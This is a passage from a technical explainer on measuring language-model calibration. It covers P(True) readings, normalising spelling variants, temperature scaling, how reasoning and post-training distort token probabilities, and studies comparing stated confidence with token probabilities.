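GPT-5 Pro's error on the exam was 0.49, and Llama 4 Maverick's was the highest listed, at 0.83. The different formulas can't account for such a gap. The questions probably explain most of it. A quarter of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* are about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models identified these as unanswerable and stated 25% confidence. A chemistry question on the exam, by contrast, has an answer that an expert could work out, and a model can produce a plausible solution without detecting its mistake.

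Errors in the answer key may add to the exam's figures. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Newer models are more accurate, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, but the page's headline result covers only accuracy.

Other 2026 results vary just as much with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors on proof problems of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point.

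*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst recent figure for a leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. Its stated probabilities averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have got by stating 10% every time. The result shows that the model is poor at judging which open problems it can solve. However, choosing problems by their high estimates tends to select those with overestimates, so the model's average overconfidence could be lower on problems that someone else chose.

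Nearly all of these figures come from outside the companies that built the models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of tests but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4, which showed how reinforcement learning from human feedback had changed the model's calibration.

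## Reading a probability from the model's tokens

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities doesn't have to ask the model for its confidence. On a true/false item, the probabilities of the first answer token give a full-range answer. If the model puts 83% on "True" and 17% on "False", that means an 83% probability that the statement is true. Open questions need a second step, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. The tester shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true. The probability the model puts on "True" is called P(True).

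### P(True) step by step

The prompt can look like this:

> Question: What is the diameter of a golf hole?
>
> Proposed answer: 4.25 inches
>
> Is this answer true or false? Reply with one word.

The tester runs the model for a single token and reads the probabilities of the candidates instead of sampling one. Software usually returns natural logarithms, so a value of −0.51 means exp(−0.51) = 0.60. Suppose the result is:

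| | Leading space | No space | Lower case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| False | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The remaining 0.10 is on other tokens, such as "Yes" and "The". The spelling variants need adding up because the model's vocabulary treats "True" with a space before it, "True" without one and "true" as different tokens. A tester who looked up only the first would read 60%. The last step is to normalise, which means dividing by the total for the two words:

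P(True) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15) = 0.83

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, starts from the raw scores *z* instead. The score for "True" is ℓ_True = ln Σ exp(*z*ᵥ), where the sum runs over the spellings of "True", and ℓ_False is the same for "False". Then

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_False − ℓ_True))

This gives the same 0.83. Turning raw scores into probabilities divides all of them by the same number, which cancels in the ratio.

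Normalising can hide a prompt that didn't work. If "True" has a probability of 0.003 and "False" 0.001, P(True) comes out at 75%, although the model would have written something else 99.6% of the time. The report should therefore include the total probability of the permitted answers. To choose their prompts for multiple-choice questions, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, wrote four versions and looked for the one that put the most total probability on the answer letters.

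Some prompts label the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the tester reads the probabilities of the letters. Models can favour a letter or a position regardless of what it stands for, so it helps to run each item again with the labels swapped and average the two results.

### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues ran the first large tests of P(True), on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their largest model did well on the true/false items they made from multiple-choice tests. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

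Judging their own answers was harder for models than judging answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues had models answer trivia questions, complete passages, do arithmetic, solve school maths problems and write short programs, then give P(True) for each of their answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, although the models could already partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the examples mainly taught the models how high or low to set the probability.

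The difficulty probably arises because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates as plausible. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. A quiz that uses P(True) on wrong options written by people may therefore overstate how well the model can check its own answers.

Showing the model several of its own attempts helped it judge whether an answer was true. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to a question such as who was the third US president, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether a particular one was true. The improvement was significant on tasks with short answers, but smaller on maths problems and programs. The list may help partly because repeated answers show which ones the model gives often.

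The Brier scores from these experiments can be misleading. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could get an excellent score by giving every program a low P(True). Larger models wrote better programs but had a harder judgment to make, and the scores on that task didn't improve with model size. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of getting a question right before seeing any answer.

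### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. It plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each plot groups the probabilities the model gave to options A to D. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams.

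The likely explanation is the reward. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right if it says "True", and each right answer earns one point. If it says "True" 80% of the time and "False" otherwise, it averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. If it always says "True", it averages 0.80. Training for the reward therefore pushes the token probability from 80% towards 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. The logarithmic penalty in the first phase of training is a proper scoring rule, so it would keep the probability at 80%.

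*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, both trained with the logarithmic penalty, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

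Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who point out that most tests give a model the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentive to guess that Massengill and Shuford found in student tests.

Further training can partly restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it on examples that included judgments of its own answers. The resulting model had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. More reinforcement learning on the same data also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. The training data covered all seven tests in the evaluation, so the result may not extend to other kinds of questions.

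### Temperature scaling

A simpler repair leaves the model alone and corrects the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number *T*, just as the sampling temperature does, but the tester applies it only when reading the confidence. For two options, a probability *p* becomes

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*T*))

At *T* = 2.5, a probability of 98% gives (0.02/0.98)^0.4 = 0.21, so *p*′ = 1/1.21, or about 83%. At the same *T*, 99.9% becomes 94%, 90% becomes 71% and 60% becomes 54%. The option with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

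Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of *T* = 2.5 on a version of their model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's probabilities looked very poorly calibrated before this adjustment, which largely fixed them on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways changing the temperature can't undo.

To find *T*, the tester tries different values on items with known answers and keeps the one with the best average logarithmic score. The tester then checks how well the correction works on a separate set of items. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fitted temperature reduced the ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.108 to 0.015 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B.

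Their own method finds *T* without an answer key, using the base model as the standard. When the base and post-trained models choose the same answer, their internal computations are similar, but the post-trained model is more confident at the end. The method picks a *T* that lowers its confidence to the base model's. When the two models disagree, copying the base model's confidence would make the post-trained model underconfident, because the base model gives a low probability to an answer it didn't choose. For those questions, the method compares how the prediction develops through the layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. The ECE was 0.029 for Llama, 0.024 for Qwen and 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B, down from 0.238 for Gemma. The method requires access to the base model, which companies that sell closed models rarely give.

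A single temperature can't correct every kind of error, because it moves all probabilities towards 50% or all away from it, but never across it. Qwen3.8-27B often gave less than 50% both to a statement and to its negation, and would do so at any temperature. A tester can correct a lean towards "no" by adding a constant to the score for "True", but then has to fit both the constant and the temperature.

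### Why written reasoning spoils the reading

All of these readings assume that the model settles the question at the answer token. If the model reasons first, it may settle the question much earlier. Once its text says "the hole is wider than the puck, so the statement is", the next token is almost certain to be "true". The 99% on that token measures how well the word fits the text before it, including reasoning that could have gone differently.

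Written as a formula, with *r* standing for a possible piece of reasoning, the model's overall probability of answering "true" is

P(true) = Σ P(*r*) · P(true | *r*)

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to "true" in 70% of runs and "false" in 30%, and the token for that answer then has a probability of 99% each time. The overall probability of "true" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, or about 70%. A tester who reads the token probability from a single run sees 99% for one of the two answers instead of this overall probability.

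Müller and colleagues compared base, post-trained and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice tests. Post-training made calibration worse in most model families, often by putting nearly all the probability on one letter, though Mistral's models were an exception. Two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, settled on one option early in their reasoning and also put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their written reasoning and kept their probabilities spread out, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they can't check because the providers don't publish enough about how they train their models.

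A tester can avoid the problem by asking the model to answer without reasoning first. The probability then describes that immediate answer, which may be different from and worse than the one the model would give after reasoning. Alternatively, the tester can let the model reason in many separate runs and average the results, as in the formula.

### Scoring a whole answer

If an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. This is the answer's likelihood. In practice, software adds up the logarithms:

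ln P(answer) = Σ ln P(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens)

Every extra token makes the product of the token probabilities smaller, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one even if it is right. Length normalisation divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Length normalisation can overcorrect. Suppose a question asks what bees collect from flowers, and the options are "nectar" and "small drops of water". The model gives "nectar", a single token, a probability of 0.20. For the other option, it gives "small" 0.02, "drops" 0.5, "of" 0.9 and "water" 0.9, for a product of 0.0081. Normalising over the two options gives nectar 0.20/(0.20 + 0.0081) = 96%. But the geometric mean of the four probabilities is 0.30, so with length normalisation the wrong option wins with 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.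 This happens because "of" and "water" are easy to predict once the phrase has begun, whether or not the phrase is the right answer.

When the options are answer letters or the words "true" and "false", each is one token, and the two methods agree. For long solutions, the likelihood of the text is no use as a probability that the answer is right. Müller and colleagues found that answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens. Even if each token had a probability of 99.9%, the product over an answer of that length would be only 9%. They also tested a version that counts only changes of meaning as uncertainty, but its scores still fell towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

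### Does P(True) still work?

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions, and neither tested the leading closed models. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answering questions from seven science and maths tests. They then asked the post-trained and reasoning models for P(True). Many of these models gave values near 100% almost every time, and the calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness.

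Müller and colleagues attribute this to post-training, since P(True) depends on the same kind of token probability that had collapsed in their multiple-choice experiment. The long solutions may also have contributed, because after a model has written a page arguing for an answer, "True" is the natural next word.

Müller and colleagues also argue that temperature scaling can't repair a collapse, because it only helps if higher scores still go with right answers. That is correct, but scores near 100% may still rank right answers above wrong ones. If right answers typically got 99.99% and wrong ones 99.9%, a temperature of 5 would turn these into 86% and 80%. A calibration plot hides this difference because both scores fall in its top group. AUROC would show it, but they didn't use AUROC to judge the methods. Their results are strong evidence against reading P(True) as a percentage after a long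 solution, but weaker evidence that it can't rank answers.

Phalod did measure ranking, on five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model chose answers to multiple-choice questions by length-normalised likelihood, then gave P(True) for each chosen answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which has hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of the three measures.

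| Test and model | Length-normalised likelihood | Plain likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
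| Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

P(True) was clearly the best measure for three models on the science questions and for none on the misconceptions. Phalod suggests that P(True) may fall when a model's reasoning was shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. That would explain TinyLlama's score of 0.363, which is worse than chance, because a model that has learned a misconception would both give it as an answer and rate it as true. Phalod doesn't claim to have shown this, since the two tests differ in many other ways. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only 28% of the science questions right, so they had little knowledge for any measure to detect.

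The best results may overstate how well P(True) works. Length normalisation can select an answer such as "small drops of water", which the model would readily judge wrong if asked about it. P(True) then scores well for catching mistakes that a better way of choosing answers would have avoided. The answers in the plain likelihood column also aren't exactly the same as those in the other two, because they were chosen by plain likelihood.

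A practical comparison is to keep only the most confident half of the answers and measure how many are wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions, 12.1% were wrong with P(True) and 14.8% with plain likelihood. On the misconception questions, 35.1% were wrong with P(True) and 25.7% with plain likelihood. Plain likelihood also needs no second prompt.

The wording of that prompt made little difference on the science questions, but on TruthfulQA, asking Qwen2.5 1.5B to audit the answer raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. In some cases P(True) ranked answers better than length-normalised likelihood but had a worse Brier score or ECE. A tester who wants percentages therefore has to recalibrate P(True) on items of the same kind, even where it ranks answers well.

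Older results using the probabilities of multiple-choice answer letters show that the model matters as much as the method. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

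### Averaging over confidence digits

A tester can also combine the two kinds of confidence by asking for a number and reading the probabilities of the possible numbers. The easiest scale uses the digits 0 to 9, because a number such as 95 may take two tokens. Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.70, "8" 0.20, "7" 0.05 and "5" 0.05. The expected value is

0.70 × 9 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.5

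If 9 stands for certainty, the expected value of 8.5 converts to 8.5/9, or 94%, while the most likely reply, "9", would count as 100%. The expected value also separates answers that would otherwise tie. Another answer with probability 0.95 on "9" and 0.05 on "8" gets the same reply, but its expected value is 8.95, or 99%.

For the half-range scale, the tester can label the six choices from 50% to 100% with the letters A to F and average the percentages in the same way. The expected value is the mean you would get by asking for the number many times at temperature 1 after the same text, so it is overconfident if those numbers are.

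It also adds little if the model almost always writes the same digit. Using only ten digits may do little harm in itself. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, its AUROC on maths tests was 0.79 with digits and 0.82 with two-decimal probabilities.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some providers return no token probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens. The tester can then estimate them by repeating the prompt at temperature 1 and counting the answers. If "true" comes up in 17 of 20 runs, the estimate is 85%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Estimating probabilities near 0% or 100% takes many more runs. A model with a 90% probability of saying "true" will say it in all 20 runs about one time in eight, so that result doesn't distinguish 90% from 99.9%.

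If the model reasons before it answers, each run has to include new reasoning. The share of runs that end in "true" then estimates the probability of "true" across all the reasoning the model might produce, which can't be read from a single token. This method is called sampling agreement, and Müller and colleagues found that it was the only one of four methods that was well calibrated on long answers. They used ten runs per question, or ten per option for multiple-choice questions, and grouped the runs by final answer. Grouping is simple for options and numbers, but free text requires deciding which wordings mean the same thing.

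Post-training can affect agreement between sampled answers too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also grouped sampled answers by meaning, and found that the version of Mistral 7B with preference training was miscalibrated on that measure, while base models with a billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated. Rewarding a model for its most likely answer raises that answer's token probability and makes the model repeat it more often, which increases agreement.

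Agreement between runs also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as answering "false" in all ten runs because it has learned that a puck is 5 inches wide. Ten runs per item on a hundred-item quiz make a thousand runs, so it is sensible to check first, on a few dozen items, whether the answers vary at all.

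## When the stated number and the token probability disagree

Suppose a model answers "true" to the puck item and writes that its answer is 95% likely to be right, although the token probability of "true" was 60%. The 60% means that, at temperature 1, the same prompt would produce "true" in about six runs out of ten and "false" in the other four. The stated 95% is a claim about how likely the answer is to be right.

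The stated number and the token probability can still conflict. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 60% and "false" 40%, but writes 95% whichever answer it gives. At temperature 1, 60% of its runs are right if the statement is true, and 40% if it is false. Over many such items, at most 60% of the answers can be right, so the stated number is at least 35 points too high. This limit doesn't apply to greedy decoding, because the model then answers "true" every time, and those answers could be right 95% of the time.

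Averaging the stated numbers over many runs also brings them closer to the token probability. If "false" at 95% counts as a 5% chance that the statement is true, the average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%.

A single item can't show which number is more accurate, and both may be wrong. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that have a token probability of 60%. If 80 out of 100 such answers are right under greedy decoding, the stated number is 15 points too high and the token probability is 20 points too low.

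### Comparisons that disagree

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the probabilities models assigned to their answers. It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B on trivia, science exam questions and questions that invite misconceptions. With one guess per question, the stated number had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On trivia, for example, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 for its stated numbers and 0.078 for its answer probabilities. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, the stated number had the lower ECE in 14 combinations.

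The stated number's advantage was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the most confident answers, and the stated number did better in only 8 of the 15 combinations.

Many of the models were closed, so Tian and colleagues compared the stated numbers with sampling agreement instead of token probabilities. They ran each question ten times and grouped answers with the same meaning. The two methods could pick different answers to the same question, so part of the difference may come from the answers rather than the confidence in them.

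Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, tested whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with the probability it gives its answer. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from five collections and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. They then asked the model how certain it was of that answer, on a scale of phrases from "very certain" (scored as 1) to "very uncertain" (scored as 0). They compared the two numbers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4, depending on the questions, but averaged about zero for the original GPT-3 and for two small open models.

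Some mismatches are reasonable. In one example, the question was where you met your best friend since kindergarten. The model gave "school" a token probability of 0.99 but a stated certainty of only 0.2. "School" is clearly the intended answer, but nobody can know where a stranger met a friend. The token probability reflects the choice among the given options, while the stated certainty may reflect doubt about the question itself.

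*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) also found a low correlation between the stated number and the token probability for single answers. The correlation was much higher in most cases when answers were combined into ten groups, because averaging removes much of the variation between items. The two numbers can therefore follow the same overall trend and still differ on the answer a user wants to check.

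Stated confidence and token probability can correlate even when one is much higher than the other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured this gap in small open models, using several versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the mean stated confidence of the five main models was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above mean token probability.

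| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Llama 3.2 3B was overconfident at every level. Its mean stated confidence was about 85%, while its mean token probability was about 31%. The token probabilities, unlike the stated numbers, showed that the model was close to guessing. On four easier tests, stated confidence usually had about the same expected calibration error (ECE) as token probability, or a lower one, so small models don't always do worse when they state a number.

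The table leaves out prompt versions in which fewer than 80% of replies contained a readable number, so each row uses only two or three of the five versions. With one version of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of its replies on a test of sentiment. The token figures depend on normalising over the permitted answers. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B on the sentiment test, where the ECE was 0.891 without normalising and 0.066 with it.

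### One answer, several token probabilities

These studies used different models, questions and answer formats, and they measured the token probability in different ways. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much the measurement method alone can change the result. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, covering trivia, science, misconceptions and general knowledge. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 items.

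Each model first gave a short answer and a probability in one reply, using greedy decoding. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated number and the mark fixed, and measured the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. For answers with several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked how wide a golf hole is and answers "4.25 inches". In the bare version, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the reply starts with "4.25 inches". A second version moves "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the reply. A third version uses the prompt that produced the answer, which asks for a short best guess and its probability, and the reply starts with "Guess:".

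| Signal | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score, reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token score, original prompt and "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated number | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The stated number separates right answers from wrong ones better than the token score read after the bare question (AUROC 0.702 versus 0.568), but worse than the token score read after the original prompt (0.757). The original prompt raised the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations, so it must have changed which answers ranked above others, not just raised every score.

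The signal with the better AUROC changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these both leads were too large to attribute to chance. The better-calibrated signal also changed in 8 combinations, all by clear margins.

The average ECE of the token score was nearly the same with both prompts, but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. It averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. At those averages, a model that gets 80% of the questions right would be 65 points underconfident with the bare question and 7 points underconfident with the original prompt. A model that gets only 30% right would be 15 points underconfident with the bare question and 43 points overconfident with the original prompt. The same change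 of prompt can therefore make calibration look much better on an easy quiz and much worse on a hard one.

Kim and Kang next added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. When the reply started with "Answer:", an instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. When the reply started with "Guess:", this request changed the AUROC by only −0.002, but it raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732. So two testers who don't mention confidence can still get different results if only one asks for a short answer.

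The token score also ranks answers more accurately when it is read under the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt that didn't ask for a probability. For these answers, the token score had an AUROC of 0.775 under that same prompt, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations, but many of their replies didn't follow the format and had to be dropped. Recalibration doesn't remove the problem, because in all 20 combinations a correction fitted to one prompt's token scores gave worse Brier scores on another prompt's token scores than a correction fitted to that second prompt.

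Strict marking can also change the comparison. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a listed answer, accuracy fell. This moved accuracy closer to the low token scores from the bare question and further from the high stated numbers. The difference between the two ECEs changed by 0.181 on average, although the confidence scores stayed the same. With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were already too high, and the difference changed by only 0.005.

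Some of this matters less for a true/false quiz. When the models chose among lettered options, changing the prompt moved the ECE comparison by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and the signal with the better AUROC never changed. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with ECE changes of 0.148 on general knowledge and 0.343 on science. But even the simpler prompt told the models to reply with one letter, so the smaller effect may come from that instruction as much as from the options. Kim and Kang didn't test true/false items, closed models or models that reason before answering.

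### Answers supplied by the tester

Kim and Kang also tested what affects the stated number. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model add only the probability. They used either the answer from the answer key or another model's wrong answer to the same question. If no such wrong answer was available, they used the right answer to an unrelated question.

The models easily rejected the unrelated answers, giving them a mean confidence of 18%. Plausible mistakes were much harder to detect. On average, a right answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got the same confidence in 46% of pairs and less in 22%.

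On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right answer. It hadn't been told which answer was its own, so the extra confidence may come from agreement with what the model has learned rather than from recognising its own work. This fits the earlier finding that models state more confidence in answers placed in their own turn of a chat, but it also shows that a model can favour an answer without that cue.

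The spelling of a supplied answer also affected confidence. The trivia questions list several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 11.4 points higher when the models were given the standard form instead of the first alternative on the list. When the models answered correctly, their answer matched the standard form in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%. Confidence in a right answer given in the alternative form was 1.9 points lower than in another model's wrong answer.

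Anyone who converts an open question into a true/false item should write the true and false versions in equally familiar forms. Otherwise, part of the difference in confidence may come from the wording.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies, which contained fifteen comparisons between stated confidence and another kind. Only eleven of the fifteen stated the prompt and position in which the other confidence was measured. Six of these measured it under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five under one that did. They recommend reporting:

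- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer;
- confirmation that the token probability and the mark both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full prompt used to read the token probability, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), and where the answer starts;
- how the probabilities of several tokens were combined;
- the marking rule and answer format;
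- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE;
- how the ECE was calculated, including its groups;
- an interval for the difference between the two signals, calculated on the same items;
- the source and exact wording of any answer the tester supplied.

The rule about the model's own answer prevents a mistake that can look like an improvement. When Kim and Kang used the token probability of the answer in the key instead of the model's own answer, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783 under the original prompt. The key's answer gets a high probability mainly when the model has given that same answer, so this score uses information from the key that nobody would have when using the model on new questions.

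### Wording, post-training and imitation

One explanation for the disagreement is that a token probability is spread over the different ways of wording an answer, while a stated number isn't. The prompt experiment supports this: when the reply started with "Answer:", adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the mean token score of the same answers from 0.185 to 0.562. A chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a reply that begins with "4.25" may be unlikely even when the model is sure about the golf hole.

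But wording can't explain every difference. Karmakar and Chatterjee read the probabilities of answer letters, which leave almost no choice of wording, and the stated numbers were still at least 25 points higher on the hard test. Tian and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, and the two kinds of confidence still had different calibration errors.

Post-training is another possible cause, because rewarding a model for its best answer pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%. This fits the results of Tian and colleagues' *Just Ask for Calibration*, which found that the stated numbers were often less overconfident than estimates based on how consistently the model gave the same answer across runs. The paper also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generally made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated.

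Inflated token probabilities don't explain the results on MMLU-Pro, where post-trained models had much lower token probabilities than stated numbers. Inflation would have made that gap smaller, so something must also have raised the stated numbers.

Post-training may help the stated number and the token probability agree on which answers are more certain. Kumar and colleagues found an average rank correlation between the two of −0.01 for the original GPT-3, 0.16 for a version trained to follow instructions, and 0.33 for one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the original model may simply have been bad at rating answers when asked, so the rise may reflect better use of the scale rather than a closer link between the two signals.

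A model may also imitate the way people write about confidence when it states a number. If its training text contains many expressions of high confidence and few of doubt, it could learn to write "95%" after almost any answer. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looked for evidence of this in the training data. For each reply, its method finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer and ten that resemble the expression of confidence, then estimates which set had more influence on the stated confidence.

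Larger models did not rely more than smaller ones on the examples about the subject. Models relied on these examples more for questions they had answered correctly, and post-training raised this reliance in some models and lowered it in others. This suggests that phrases about confidence influence the stated number. However, the method finds examples by similar wording, so it can miss a differently worded text that taught the model the same fact.

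Imitation can't be the whole explanation either. A model that only copied the usual phrases would have given about the same confidence to the unrelated and plausible answers in Kim and Kang's test, but the model they tested gave 18% to the unrelated answers and about 76% to the plausible ones.

### Separate signals inside the model

The stated number and the token probability may come from different computations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the position just after the answer explained 38%.

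The experimenters then copied the activity at that position from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it, although the question and answer receiving the activity stayed the same. As a control, they copied activity between answers with similar confidence, which changed the stated confidence much less. The activity at that position therefore carries information about confidence that the model uses when it writes the number.

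The stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token log probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The study calls it a richer evaluation than a readout of the token probabilities, and the two signals may contain different information even though they were about equally useful.

Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The activity in each layer of a model is a long list of numbers, and a weighted sum of these can predict some property of the reply. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. One set of weights predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 runs, and another predicted the confidence it would state.

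In the base version of Qwen2.5, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model for its confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer.

This result is hard to interpret on its own because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Different sets of weights can also predict the same property equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions for each property. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random groups. This supports the claim that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence mostly separately.

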